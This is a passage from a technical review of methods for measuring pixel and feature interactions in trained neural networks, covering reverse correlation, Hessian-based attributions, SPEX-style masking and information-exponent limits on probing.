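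With 10,000 probes, $G$ has 100 million entries whether the probes are digits or photographs. The method reduces the memory needed, but not the number of probes. If there are fewer probes than coefficients, many quadratic functions fit the responses perfectly, and the penalty selects the one with the smallest coefficients. With 10,000 probes of a digit-sized image and interactions spread over all pairs of pixels, that function would predict only about 3% of the variance that the interactions produce in new probes.

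Regression by least squares or maximum likelihood also removes the need for Gaussian noise. As xcorr explains, the simple averaging formulas require such noise because they rely on the known moments of the normal distribution. With regression, the best-fitting terms still depend on which probes the experimenter used.

### Fitting a small cascade

Instead of a polynomial, the experimenter can fit a small network to the decisions. A network with ten templates over 784 pixels needs fewer than 8,000 weights. A convolutional version that uses the same 5 by 5 template everywhere needs only 25 weights for it, and can represent the brightest-spot detector on which the low-rank method fails. According to xcorr, researchers have successfully fitted models to other models, for example to compress neural networks, although the idea sounds silly.

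DiMattina and Baker (2019), in *Modeling second-order boundary perception*, fitted such a cascade to human decisions about the boundary between two textures. The textures had the same average brightness but different contrast, so no template applied to pixels could detect the boundary. The side with the higher contrast varied at random, so a template applied to local contrast would have given a positive output on some trials and a negative output on others for the same boundary. Averaging would have cancelled these outputs.

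Their first stage is a fixed set of filters that turns the image into a map of local contrast, $x$. The second stage has two templates, one for each direction in which the boundary could tilt:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}, \qquad u = |w_R \cdot x|^{\alpha} - |w_L \cdot x|^{\alpha} + v_0$$

The absolute values make the sign of each output irrelevant. DiMattina and Baker estimated both templates, the exponent $\alpha$ and the bias $v_0$ from 4,000 trials per observer when the difference in contrast varied from trial to trial, and from 6,000 when it stayed the same. With a penalty on large weights, these trials were enough to fit a model with hundreds of parameters.

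When the boundary tilted 45 degrees either way, the fitted templates covered both textures entirely. In a second task, with tilts of only 6 or 7 degrees, the weights were concentrated near the boundary. The exponent was usually between 1.5 and 2, close to squaring.

Across observers, the model's percentage correct on trials left out of the fitting had a correlation of at least 0.97 with the observers' own. When the model always chose the likelier answer, it scored 6 to 8 percentage points higher than the observers, because people's responses also contain random errors.

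A model can match a person's accuracy while making its mistakes on different trials. DiMattina and Baker therefore also estimated the correlation between the model's decision variable and the observer's among trials with the same tilt and contrast. The correlation averaged about 0.25, which was clearly above zero, and the observers' own inconsistency limited how high it could go. A trained network has no such inconsistency, so a correlation of 0.25 with its logit would mean that the fitted cascade had missed most of the computation.

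They also tested the method on simulated observers with known templates, including one that used only part of the texture and one that responded to only one tilt. The fits recovered these templates. DiMattina and Baker add that the fitted model's architecture must correspond to that of the system that produced the data. A two-stage cascade fitted to a network with dozens of layers doesn't meet this condition, so its templates can't be assumed to be parts of the network, even if they predict its decisions well.

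The experimenter can still compare several small architectures. In a third experiment, DiMattina and Baker used textures made of marks in two orientations to test whether the second stage combines the orientations or handles each separately. The data from all three observers strongly favoured the model that combines them, although the two models predicted only slightly different response rates.

### Changing the input space

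An interaction between pixels can be a first-order effect in other coordinates. The outputs of a complex cell's two filters, squared and added, measure how much of a certain stripe pattern a patch of the image contains, wherever the light stripes fall. An experimenter who describes each probe by the strength of its stripe patterns can therefore go back to simple averaging. For a window $g$ centred at position $u$, the strength of the pattern with frequency $k$ in an image $s$ is

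$$P(u, k) = \left|\sum_x g(x - u)\, s(x)\, e^{-i k \cdot x}\right|^2$$

Local spectral reverse correlation averages these values, weighted by the response. If 7 by 7 windows tile a 28 by 28 image, there are 16 windows with 25 distinct frequencies each, so the experimenter estimates 400 numbers instead of 307,720. However, the spectrum contains no information about where the light and dark parts fall within a window. The method can't distinguish a light line from a dark one, or show how a system combines different frequencies.

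Oleskiw, Raghavan and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping models of V1 and V2 selectivity with local spectral reverse correlation*, applied the method to two-layer networks fitted to neurons in two visual areas of the macaque brain. The networks predicted the neurons' responses well but had too many parameters to interpret directly. The researchers gave them thousands of noise images in which each pixel took one of three values. The resulting maps were qualitatively similar to maps measured directly from neurons in separate experiments. The procedure is much like the experiments on image classifiers, since it also applies reverse correlation to a trained network. However, the similarity between the two sets of maps doesn't measure how accurate the networks' maps are.

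Only a nonlinear change of coordinates can turn interactions into first-order effects. Borji and Lin's 250 components for handwritten digits are a linear change. Using them would cut the second-order kernel to 31,375 entries, but any interactions among the pixels would become interactions among the components.

Experimenters can also build the probes from objects. In *Efficient nonlinear receptive field estimation across processing stages of sensory systems*, Büttner (2024) showed cells in the mouse retina white squares with random starting positions and directions of movement, then related each cell's spikes to these parameters instead of to pixels.

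| Cells recorded | Receptive field found with moving objects | Receptive field found with white noise |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse retina | 99.3% | 49.9% |
| A region of the mouse brain that receives input from the retina | 94.7% | 28% |

In mouse retinas, 90% of the successful estimates took less than 3 minutes with objects, compared with 14 minutes for white noise. The two methods gave comparable results in primate retinas, which Büttner attributes to more linear processing. The advantage in mice doesn't come only from the coordinates, since the moving squares also made the cells fire much more than white noise did. For a classifier, the equivalent would be to draw shapes with random positions, sizes and colours and average the logit for each parameter. This could not reveal the effect of anything the chosen parameters leave out.

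### Using the network's gradients

Someone with access to a network's weights can also use its gradients, as SmoothGrad does for first-order effects. Applying the Gaussian identity to each component of the gradient gives

$$E[\nabla f(x)\, x^T] = \sigma^2\, E[\nabla^2 f(x)] = \sigma^2 K$$

The covariance between the gradient and the noise contains the second-order kernel. This also works for ReLU networks, because the gradient changes when the noise moves the input across a border between linear regions.

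For $|x_1 + x_2| - |x_1 - x_2|$, the average gradient is zero. When the slope for pixel 1 isn't zero, it is 2 if pixel 2 is positive and −2 if pixel 2 is negative, so multiplying it by pixel 2 gives a positive number. The average of this product over all inputs is 1.13, which is the kernel's entry for the pair.

The experimenter never has to store the whole matrix. To multiply $K$ by a vector $v$, it is enough to compute

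$$K v = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,E[\nabla f(x)\,(x \cdot v)]$$

Repeatedly multiplying a random vector $v$ by $K$, and rescaling after each multiplication, makes it converge on the eigenvector whose eigenvalue has the largest absolute value, as long as no other eigenvalue ties with it. For the photograph, this method uses vectors of 150,528 numbers instead of a matrix with 11.3 billion distinct entries.

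Gradients can also reduce the number of trials. If a network squares the outputs of $r$ templates, each gradient is a combination of those templates, so $r$ random probes are normally enough to find the space the templates span. An experimenter who sees only the logit needs a number of trials at least proportional to the number of pixels.

Hessian-vector products do something similar at a single input. The Hessian $\nabla^2 f(x)$ is the matrix of second derivatives, and its product with $v$ is the gradient of the number $\nabla f(x) \cdot v$. Software that computes gradients automatically can also compute this second gradient, using about as much computation as a few ordinary gradients. For a ReLU network, however, the product is zero at almost every input.

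Integrated Hessians measures interactions along the straight line from a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, to the input $x$. It applies Integrated Gradients to its own output, which for two different pixels gives

$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\, \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i \partial x_j}\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha\, d\beta$$

The values for all pairs, including each pixel paired with itself, add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. Computing all the values for one pixel takes one Hessian-vector product at each point the user samples along the line. In a ReLU network, the user first has to replace each ReLU with a smooth curve, and so explains a slightly different network.

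Integrated Hessians can give credit to a pixel paired with itself even when that pixel has no effect alone. For $f = x_1 x_2$ with a baseline of zero, the input (2, 3) gives an output of 6, and the method assigns 1.5 to each of the four positions in the matrix, including the two that pair a pixel with itself. The result also depends on the baseline, since every pixel that equals its baseline value gets zero.

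### Masking parts of one input

Masks can also reveal interactions between words, sentences or patches of an image. If an input has $n$ such features, a mask $m$ has a 1 for each feature it keeps and a 0 for each feature it hides. The output for every possible mask can be written exactly as

$$f(m) = \sum_k (-1)^{\langle m, k\rangle} F(k), \qquad F(k) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_m (-1)^{\langle m, k\rangle} f(m)$$

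where $k$ runs over all groups of features, and $\langle m, k\rangle$ counts the members of the group that the mask keeps. This is a Fourier transform for on-off inputs. It plays the role of the Wiener series, because its terms are uncorrelated when each feature has an even chance of being visible.

Averaging random masks gives the same result for a classifier that needs both of two features and for one that needs only one of them, but the Fourier coefficient for the pair differs between the two classifiers.

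| Output is 1 when | Coefficient for each feature | Coefficient for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| both features are visible | −¼ | +¼ |
| either feature is visible | −¼ | −¼ |
| exactly one feature is visible | 0 | −½ |

The coefficients for single features are negative because keeping a feature changes its factor from +1 to −1.

An input with 1,000 features has 499,500 pairs and vastly more groups of three or more. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid checking them one by one by assuming that only a few coefficients are large. They developed the method for large language models, and it works in four steps:

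1. Choose 256 related masks, using a random matrix. Their outputs give 256 sums of coefficients, and if few coefficients are large, many of these sums contain only one of them.
2. Switch a chosen set of features in every mask, hiding those that were visible and the reverse, and run the model again. A coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the switched features.
3. Repeat with other sets. The pattern of sign changes identifies the members of the group. An error-correcting code of the kind engineers use for noisy communication channels determines which sets to switch, so that a few wrong signs don't spoil the answer.
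4. Do all this for three random matrices, subtract the coefficients found so far, and look again for sums that now contain only one large coefficient.

The number of model calls is about $C\,2^b\,t \log n$ for $n$ features. With the published settings of $C = 3$, $b = 8$ and $t = 5$, and a base-2 logarithm, 1,000 features require about 38,000 calls.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering tasks. For each input, they measured how much of the variance in the model's output the recovered terms predicted over 10,000 new masks. On long inputs, SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that score each feature separately. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", those methods gave "never" and "fails" positive scores, while SPEX found an interaction between the two words.

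They also applied it to a model that described a photograph as a dog playing with a basketball. Patches showing the dog interacted positively with patches showing the ball, while patches showing different parts of the dog interacted negatively with each other because they were partly redundant.

Tens of thousands of calls to a large language model are expensive. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number about tenfold for the same accuracy. It used the observation that important interactions usually come with important interactions among fewer of the same features. When one feature was removed from a group with a large coefficient, the remaining group also had a large coefficient more than 80% of the time.

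Decision trees are good at finding this kind of structure because they split the data on one feature, then split each part on other features that matter within it. ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks and trains a series of small trees to predict the outputs, each correcting the errors of those before it. It then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest. In two of the tasks, about 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy.

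The experiments used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ model calls, or up to about 12,000 for a photograph divided into 196 patches. Butler and colleagues report predictions 15% to 25% more accurate than those of a lasso without interactions. In the two cases they timed, the total running time was three to five times shorter than that of SPEX. This gain is smaller than the tenfold cut in calls because fitting the trees also takes time.

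SPEX assumes that few interactions matter and can fail when many do, because the sums then mix several large coefficients. ProxySPEX assumes that an interaction comes with smaller ones and has trouble when it doesn't, as Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations. The last row of the table is such a case. Splitting the masks by either feature alone leaves the average output at one half in both parts, so a tree that splits on either feature first does not reduce its error.

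Researchers can hide parts of the model as well as parts of the input. Butler and colleagues treated attention heads, which move information between words, as features they could switch off in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Interactions between heads in the same layer were much stronger in deeper layers. The researchers could also remove more heads while keeping the model's accuracy on history questions when they accounted for interactions.

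### Averages over probes and explanations of one input

Some of these methods describe a network's average behaviour over many random probes, while others explain its output for one input. The two kinds of method can give different results even when both are correct. For $f = x_1 x_2 x_3$, the interaction between pixels 1 and 2 equals the value of pixel 3. It is +1 at the input (1, 1, 1) and −1 at (1, 1, −1), and it averages to zero over noise centred on zero.

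| Method | When it works well | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank quadratic model | A few filters produce the interactions | Average over the probes |
| Sparse regression | A few products matter | Average over the probes |
| Polynomial kernel regression | There are enough probes for all the coefficients | Average over the probes |
| Fitted cascade | The small network has a suitable architecture | Average over the probes |
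| Spectra or object parameters | The new coordinates capture what matters | Average over the probes |
| Gradients multiplied by noise | The experimenter has the weights and uses Gaussian noise | Average over the probes |
| Hessian-vector products | The network is smooth | One input |
| Integrated Hessians | The network is smooth and the baseline is suitable | One input, relative to the baseline |
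| SPEX | Few interactions are large | One input, averaged over masks |
| ProxySPEX | Large interactions come with smaller ones | One input, averaged over masks |

An experimenter can bring the averages closer to a single input by adding weak noise to a starting image. Generalizing from single inputs to many takes more care. Running ProxySPEX on 1,000 photographs would produce 1,000 sets of interactions, but patch 40 might show an eye in one photograph and grass in another. The experimenter would have to judge which patches show the same thing before comparing the results, and none of these methods includes that step.

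## Are low-order interactions enough to describe a deep network?

First- and second-order kernels can predict nearly all of a simple network's output, but stacked stages can also produce a response that these kernels don't predict at all. An experimenter can tell which case applies by measuring how much of the response's variance comes from low orders. Even kernels that predict the output almost perfectly don't show how the network computes it.

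### How order grows with depth

Suppose each unit turns its weighted sum $z$ into $z + \alpha z^2$ instead of using a ReLU. After one stage, the response contains products of at most two pixel values. The next stage squares sums of those products, which gives products of up to four pixel values, and a third stage gives up to eight. In general, $L$ quadratic stages produce terms up to order $2^L$, which is 1,024 for ten stages. A ReLU isn't a polynomial, so even one ReLU stage has terms of arbitrarily high order.

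The number of possible terms also grows quickly with the order. A 28 by 28 image has 80 million triples of pixels and 15.6 billion groups of four. But $2^L$ is only an upper limit. The weights determine how much each order contributes, so we can't tell from depth alone whether the high orders matter.

### A rule that low orders cannot detect

In the worst case, the low orders contribute nothing. Suppose a classifier returns A if an even number of $k$ chosen pixels are negative, and B otherwise. With A coded as +1 and B as −1, the decision is the product of the pixels' signs:

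$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{sign}(x_i)$$

For two pixels, this is the "same sign" classifier whose classification image was blank. Any term of order below $k$ leaves out at least one of the $k$ pixels. Flipping that pixel's sign reverses the decision but doesn't change the term. Noise centred on zero contains both versions equally often, so the term's average product with the decision is zero. Every kernel below order $k$ is therefore blank, however many trials the experimenter runs.

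Under unit Gaussian noise, order $k$ accounts for $(2/\pi)^k$ of the variance, which is 41% for two pixels, 26% for three and 1% for ten. Higher orders account for the rest.

A small ReLU network can follow this rule by reusing the four-unit circuit $|a + b| - |a - b|$, whose output has the sign of $ab$. If two of these circuits feed into a third, its output has the sign of $x_1x_2x_3x_4$. Three levels of circuits, with 28 ReLU units, extend this to eight pixels. This network's kernels are all blank from order one to seven.

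### The information exponent

Learning theorists study how many examples a training algorithm needs to find a template $w$ when the response is $g(w \cdot x)$. They write $g$ as a sum of Hermite polynomials ($z$, $z^2 - 1$, $z^3 - 3z$ and so on), the uncorrelated polynomials of the Wiener series. *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (Wei, Damian and Lee, 2026) defines the information exponent as the lowest order above zero with a nonzero coefficient.

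If the exponent is $k$ and the input has $d$ pixels, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) that uses each example once needs about $d^{k-1}$ examples when $k$ is at least two. Better algorithms need about $d^{k/2}$. In the worst case, no method that relies on correlations between the response and functions of the input, as reverse correlation does, can improve on $d^{k/2}$.

| Information exponent | Example of $g(z)$ | Probes for a digit, 784 pixels | Probes for a photograph, 150,528 values |
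|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ | 784 | 150,528 |
| 2 | $\lvert z\rvert$ | 784 | 150,528 |
| 3 | $z^3 - 3z$ | 22,000 | 58 million |
| 4 | $z^2e^{-z^2}$ | 615,000 | 23 billion |

These figures leave out constant and logarithmic factors, so they show how the requirement grows rather than how many probes to run.

For an exponent of 3, the experimenter doesn't have to estimate 80 million triples. With unit noise, averaging

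$$x\,(|x|^2 - d - 2)\,f(x)$$

gives a vector proportional to $w$, because it adds up the third-order terms in a way that leaves one number per pixel. A clear picture takes about $d^2$ probes. About $d^{3/2}$ give a faint one, which SGD can then refine. But if the network adds the outputs of several templates, the result is a weighted sum of those templates, so it blends them just as a classification image does.

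*Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models* (2024) shows that the exponent alone can mislead when there are several templates. When the templates are at right angles, using lower and higher orders together can greatly reduce the number of examples needed to find them. This may help with networks like the brightest-spot detector, whose second-order kernel doesn't single out its templates.

#### Changing the response before averaging

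An experimenter can sometimes lower the exponent by transforming the recorded response. *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* (2023) gives $z^3 - 3z$ as an example with exponent 3. If this is the logit of a network with $z = w \cdot x$ and $w$ has length 1, its first- and second-order kernels are zero under unit noise. The logit exceeds 2 only when $z$ exceeds 2, so recording 1 when the logit is above 2 and 0 otherwise turns the system into an ordinary threshold classifier, and the average noise becomes $0.054\,w$. A threshold at zero instead gives $-0.221\,w$, which is the template with its signs reversed.

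The generative exponent is the lowest exponent that any such transformation can achieve. According to *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), it is 2 for any polynomial $g$ with $g(-z) = g(z)$ and 1 for every other polynomial. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) finds that SGD training of a two-layer network can also benefit from the lower exponent, which is encouraging for experimenters who fit a small network to the responses. No transformation lowers the exponent of the sign-product decision, because the decision has only two values and relabelling them changes only its scale and the constant.

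#### Would a trained network use such a rule?

*Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) shows that standard SGD needs at least about $d^{k-1}$ examples, including for functions of several templates. Rules that are hard to detect by correlation are therefore also hard for a network to learn with standard SGD, which is some reason to expect low-order interactions to matter in trained networks.

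The argument has a gap, though, because the exponent depends on the inputs as well as on the rule. A network trained on photographs could learn a rule that is low-order for photographs but high-order for white noise.

### Choosing better probes

For the same reason, moving the centre of the noise can make a hidden rule visible. *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* (2025) proves that, under suitable assumptions, a random shift gives any single-template response a first-order coefficient that doesn't shrink as the number of pixels $d$ grows. When each input is +1 or −1, a random shift lets SGD use about $d^2$ examples to learn any rule that depends on a few inputs.

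A starting image provides such a shift. If the three pixels in a sign-product rule all start at 1, unit noise gives each of them a first-order weight of 0.23. With ten pixels, the weight is only 0.016, but about 37,000 probes would still be enough to put it three standard errors from zero.

The experimenter can do better by choosing each probe. Flipping the sign of one pixel at a time changes the sign-product decision only when the rule uses that pixel, so 785 calls, including one for the original, identify every pixel the rule uses in a digit-sized image. *Multiple Random Oracles Are Better Than One* (2008) describes a more general result by Mossel, O'Donnell and Servedio. Rules that depend on a few inputs are efficient to learn when the learner chooses the inputs, but provably hard to learn from statistical averages. *Interactive Learning of Single-Index Models via Stochastic Gradient Descent*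 (2026) likewise finds that the information exponent is no longer informative when the inputs aren't drawn independently. These limits therefore apply to random probing, not to every way of testing a network from outside.

### Measuring how much lies at each order

Under Gaussian noise, the variance of the response divides exactly among the orders, with no overlap:

$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = V_1 + V_2 + V_3 + \dots, \qquad V_m = \frac{\sigma^{2m}}{m!}\,\big\|E[\nabla^m f]\big\|^2$$

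Here $\nabla^m f$ contains all the derivatives of order $m$, and the squared norm is the sum of their squared averages. Setting $m = 1$ and $m = 2$ gives the formulas for the variance explained by the first- and second-order kernels.

The experimenter can learn about this division without estimating any kernels, by using pairs of related probes. For noise centred on zero, draw a probe $x$ and an independent probe $z$, then form $x' = \rho x + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,z$, so that each pixel has correlation $\rho$ between $x$ and $x'$. The outputs then satisfy

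$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(x), f(x')\big) = \rho V_1 + \rho^2 V_2 + \rho^3 V_3 + \dots$$

For $f = x_1 + x_2x_3$ and unit noise, the variance is 2 and the covariance at $\rho = 0.5$ is 0.75. If only the first two orders are present, then $V_1 + V_2 = 2$ and $0.5V_1 + 0.25V_2 = 0.75$, so each order contributes 1 to the variance.

This method can't easily separate order 11 from order 12, but it can put an upper bound on how much of the variance the low orders explain. If the outputs have correlation $R$ at a positive $\rho$, the first two orders account for at most $R/\rho^2$ of the variance. For the eight-pixel sign product, $R$ is only 0.07 at $\rho = 0.9$, which gives a bound of 8%. The true share is zero. The number of pairs needed depends on the desired precision, not on the number of pixels.

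Averaging the output over fresh noise, as in the formula for $x'$, multiplies the order-$m$ part of the response by $\rho^m$, which weakens high orders more than low ones. At $\rho = 0.9$, this leaves 81% of the first-order variance, 66% of the second-order variance and 12% of the tenth-order variance. A low-order summary may therefore describe a smoothed network well and the original network poorly.

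### A quadratic approximation to a digit network

Some trained networks have mostly low-order responses. The ProxySPEX results suggested this for single inputs. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) tested it over a distribution of inputs.

They calculated linear and quadratic approximations from a network's weights, without using probes. If the inputs are Gaussian, the weighted sum $y_j$ in each first-layer unit is Gaussian too, so the necessary averages reduce to one-dimensional integrals. For a network with one hidden layer, the first-order kernel is

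$$k = \sum_j v_j\,E[\phi'(y_j)]\,w_j$$

where $w_j$ is a unit's template, $v_j$ its output weight and $\phi$ its nonlinearity. For ReLU units without constants, the average slope is ½, which gives the formula in the section on stacked stages.

Belrose and Rigg trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer on handwritten digits. They tested linear and quadratic approximations of it on random inputs with the same class means and covariances as the digits. The exact quadratic calculation took too much computation for this mixture of classes, so they started from the solution for standard Gaussian noise and refined it on samples. At the end of training, the quadratic approximation explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. The linear approximation got much worse between about 500 and 4,000 training steps, while the quadratic one hardly changed. Belrose and Rigg interpret this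 as a phase in which the network learned pairwise structure.

They also took the test digits and removed the pixel patterns that mattered most to the linear approximation. Removing four patterns cut the network's accuracy to below 50%, and removing all ten cut it to near chance, although people could still read the digits. The approximation had evidently captured patterns that the network's accuracy depends on.

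These results are strong evidence for this network, but it had only one hidden layer. The activity is generally no longer Gaussian after a nonlinear stage, so the exact calculation doesn't extend directly to deeper networks.

### Means and covariances from layer to layer

Fischer, René and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions*, studied deeper digit networks, with one to four hidden layers of 100 units. They described each class of digits by its mean and covariance, and calculated how each layer changes them. For a unit that computes $z + \alpha z^2$, if $z$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, the mean output is

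$$\mu + \alpha\mu^2 + \alpha s^2$$

A difference in variance between two classes can therefore become a difference in their means, which a later layer can use to separate them.

Networks trained on the real digits reached about 94% accuracy. Training on Gaussian samples with the same class means and covariances lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. Also tracking only means and covariances through the layers lowered it by another 0.9 points. Fischer and colleagues conclude that the internal layers mostly process means and covariances, while the input layer also uses higher-order statistics of the images.

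This result describes how activity varies across many images, whereas a kernel in input space describes how the output depends on the pixels of one image. Even if means and covariances are enough to describe the activity entering each stage, four quadratic stages can produce 16th-order terms in the pixels. So the result doesn't imply that first- and second-order kernels from pixels to logits would predict 91% of the decisions.

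Means and covariances aren't always enough between layers, either. Fischer and colleagues built a task in which two classes had identical means and covariances. A model limited to those statistics did no better than guessing, while the networks reached at least 96% accuracy. Adding third-order statistics in the first layer closed most of the gap.

On CIFAR-10, the limited model reached 37.6% accuracy and the networks 34.8%. Convolutional networks are far more accurate, which Fischer and colleagues attribute to the architectures extracting different statistical information.

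### Is there a linear model inside a ReLU network?

Satkiewicz (2025), in *Tapping into the Black Box*, proposes that a trained ReLU network approximates a simpler model that is linear in its paths. A path runs from one pixel through one unit in each layer to the output. Treating constants as an extra input, the network's output is

$$f(x) = \sum_p g_p(x)\,x_{i(p)}\,\omega_p$$

where $x_{i(p)}$ is the pixel at the start of path $p$, and $\omega_p$ is the product of the weights along it. The gate $g_p(x)$ is 1 if every unit on the path is on, and 0 otherwise.

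This formula is exact, but the output isn't linear in the pixels because the gates depend on the image. A network with 784 pixels and four hidden layers of 100 units also has 78 billion paths. The first-order kernel replaces each gate with the share of probes for which the path is open, so it loses the information about which images open that path.

Satkiewicz goes further than the formula and hypothesises that a more stable set of gates emerges early in training and largely determines the network's output from then on. To approximate the effect of these gates, Satkiewicz replaces each unit's on-off gate with a smooth curve when calculating gradients, so that barely active units count for less. In three networks trained on ImageNet, the features in the resulting pictures are much more recognisable than those in ordinary gradients.

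The pictures are weak evidence for the hypothesis, since a recognisable picture can describe a classifier poorly. The experiments don't construct the proposed model or compare its outputs with the network's. Satkiewicz also found it harder to get pictures of similar quality from a newer version of ResNet50. Even if the hypothesis is correct, it doesn't imply that one pixel template describes the network, because the proposed gates vary from image to image.

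### Estimating one stage at a time

Someone who can record activity inside a network can avoid the problem of stacked nonlinearities by estimating each layer separately. A unit's weighted sum is exactly linear in the outputs of the layer below, so regression can recover its weights.

Ikemoto (2026), in *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks*, did this in networks whose units fire only when noise is present. If $z_i$ is the output of a unit and $d_j$ is the weighted sum in a unit of the next layer, the estimated weight between them is

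$$\hat W_{ji} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(d_j, z_i)}{\mathrm{Var}(z_i)}$$

Ikemoto used the estimated weights to reconstruct the updates that backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients for training, would make. The networks classified digits and had 256 units in each hidden layer.

| Hidden layers | Lowest correlation between estimated and true weights | Lowest cosine between updates and backpropagation | Lowest cosine after correcting for shared noise |
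|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.997 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.981 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.943 | 0.38 | 0.83 |

The estimates get worse with depth because units in the same layer receive noise from the same earlier units, so their outputs vary together. The regression then attributes to one unit some of its neighbours' effect, just as correlated pixels smear a classification image. More samples don't remove this error, but regressing on all the units at once does. Ikemoto also found a correction that takes less computation. It repeats the noise in the earlier layers and compares only samples that share it. With this correction, the measured weights had a correlation of 1.000 with the true ones at every depth.

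Ikemoto also tried relating each unit directly to the network's final error, without estimating the stages in between. On a task that required learning a sine curve, this gave a mean squared error of 0.035, compared with 0.00056 for the stage-by-stage method and 0.00057 for backpropagation. Using more than 16 samples per input didn't help, because the direct regression treats the combined effect of all later stages as linear.

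An ordinary network has no internal noise, so the experimenter would have to add some at every layer. Anyone with that much access can usually read the weights directly. The weights are only a starting point for an explanation, since a network's developers have them and may still not know how it reaches a decision.

### The same kernels from different mechanisms

Two networks can share their low-order kernels and still make very different decisions. Compare the logits

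$$f = x_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad f = x_1 + 3\,\mathrm{sign}(x_2x_3x_4x_5)$$

Under unit noise, the two networks have identical first-, second- and third-order kernels. But if each network returns A when its logit is positive, they agree on only about half of the probes, because the sign product nearly always determines the output of the network that includes it. Measuring the variance would reveal the problem, since the linear term accounts for only 10% of that network's variance.

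If the multiplier is reduced from 3 to 0.1, the linear term accounts for 99% of the variance and predicts 96% of the decisions, but the low-order kernels still contain no trace of the four other pixels. This summary would be adequate for predicting decisions on similar noise, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which pixels the network uses.

Even the kernels of every order together can't determine which mechanism a network uses. For example, a network can compute the larger of two pixel values as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ or as $x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. The hidden units in the two versions detect opposite differences, but the outputs are equal for every input, so all the kernels are equal.

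An experimenter can distinguish these networks by changing their internal activity. Both networks return 2 for the input (2, 1). Switching off the ReLU unit reduces the output to 1 in the network that computes $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, but has no effect in the other, whose unit is already off.
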